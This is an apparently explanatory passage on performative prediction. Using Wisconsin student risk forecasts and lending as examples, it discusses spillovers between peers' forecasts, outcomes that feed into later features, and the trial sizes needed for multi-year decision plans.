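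When a person's forecast also affects their friends' outcomes, a randomised test can be more misleading than ordinary records. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a person's outcome rises by α for each unit of their own forecast and by β for each unit of their friends' average forecast. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, raising everyone's forecast by 0.1 raises outcomes by 0.04. An experiment that changes one person's forecast at a time would predict a rise of only 0.03. If friends are so alike that they always get the same forecast, a model fitted to ordinary records attributes the combined effect of 0.4 to the person's own forecast, and so predicts the correct rise.

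The records must still meet one of the conditions for learning from past data. Randomising forecasts independently doesn't work here because neighbours would no longer get the same forecast, so only the conditions that assume separable effects remain. Randomising whole schools avoids this problem if most of the influence is between students at the same school.

K29's final predictor may lose its calibration when the school stops updating it and applies it to everyone. This changes the forecasts that other students receive, and a student's chances depend on those forecasts.

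### When today's outcome becomes tomorrow's feature

Wisconsin produced new forecasts for middle-school students every year. If a warning in seventh grade leads to tutoring, the student's eighth-grade test scores may rise, and the next forecast uses those scores as features. The same thing happens in lending. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a default costs the lender money and also makes the borrower poorer, which affects later applications.

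Ordinary performative prediction doesn't cover this either. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that it assumes the world has no memory, so the response to each model doesn't depend on earlier models. Researchers have extended the framework to settings with memory, but the guarantees for outcome performativity don't automatically carry over.

A response model can still correctly predict how each decision would affect a student with given features within a single year, but the best decision for that year may not be the best overall. Suppose intensive exam practice gives a student a 0.8 chance of passing this year and 0.5 next year, while teaching study skills gives 0.7 and 0.8. Exam practice is the better choice in a model of this year's results, but teaching study skills leads to more expected passes over the two years (1.5 rather than 1.3).

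K29's final predictor can lose its calibration here too, because earlier forecasts change the mix of students who arrive in later years.

The school could restore the outcome-only setting by treating several years as one case. The features would be those on record at the start, the decision would be a plan for all the years, and the outcome would be graduation. But if the school chooses each year whether to help, there are 16 possible plans over four years. By the earlier formula for trial data, going from 2 decisions to 16 raises the number of cases needed from about 71,000 to 4.5 million. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so the trial would need around 70 years of students. A sharper inequality allows the requirement to grow only in proportion to the number of plans, but the trial would still need nearly nine years of students.
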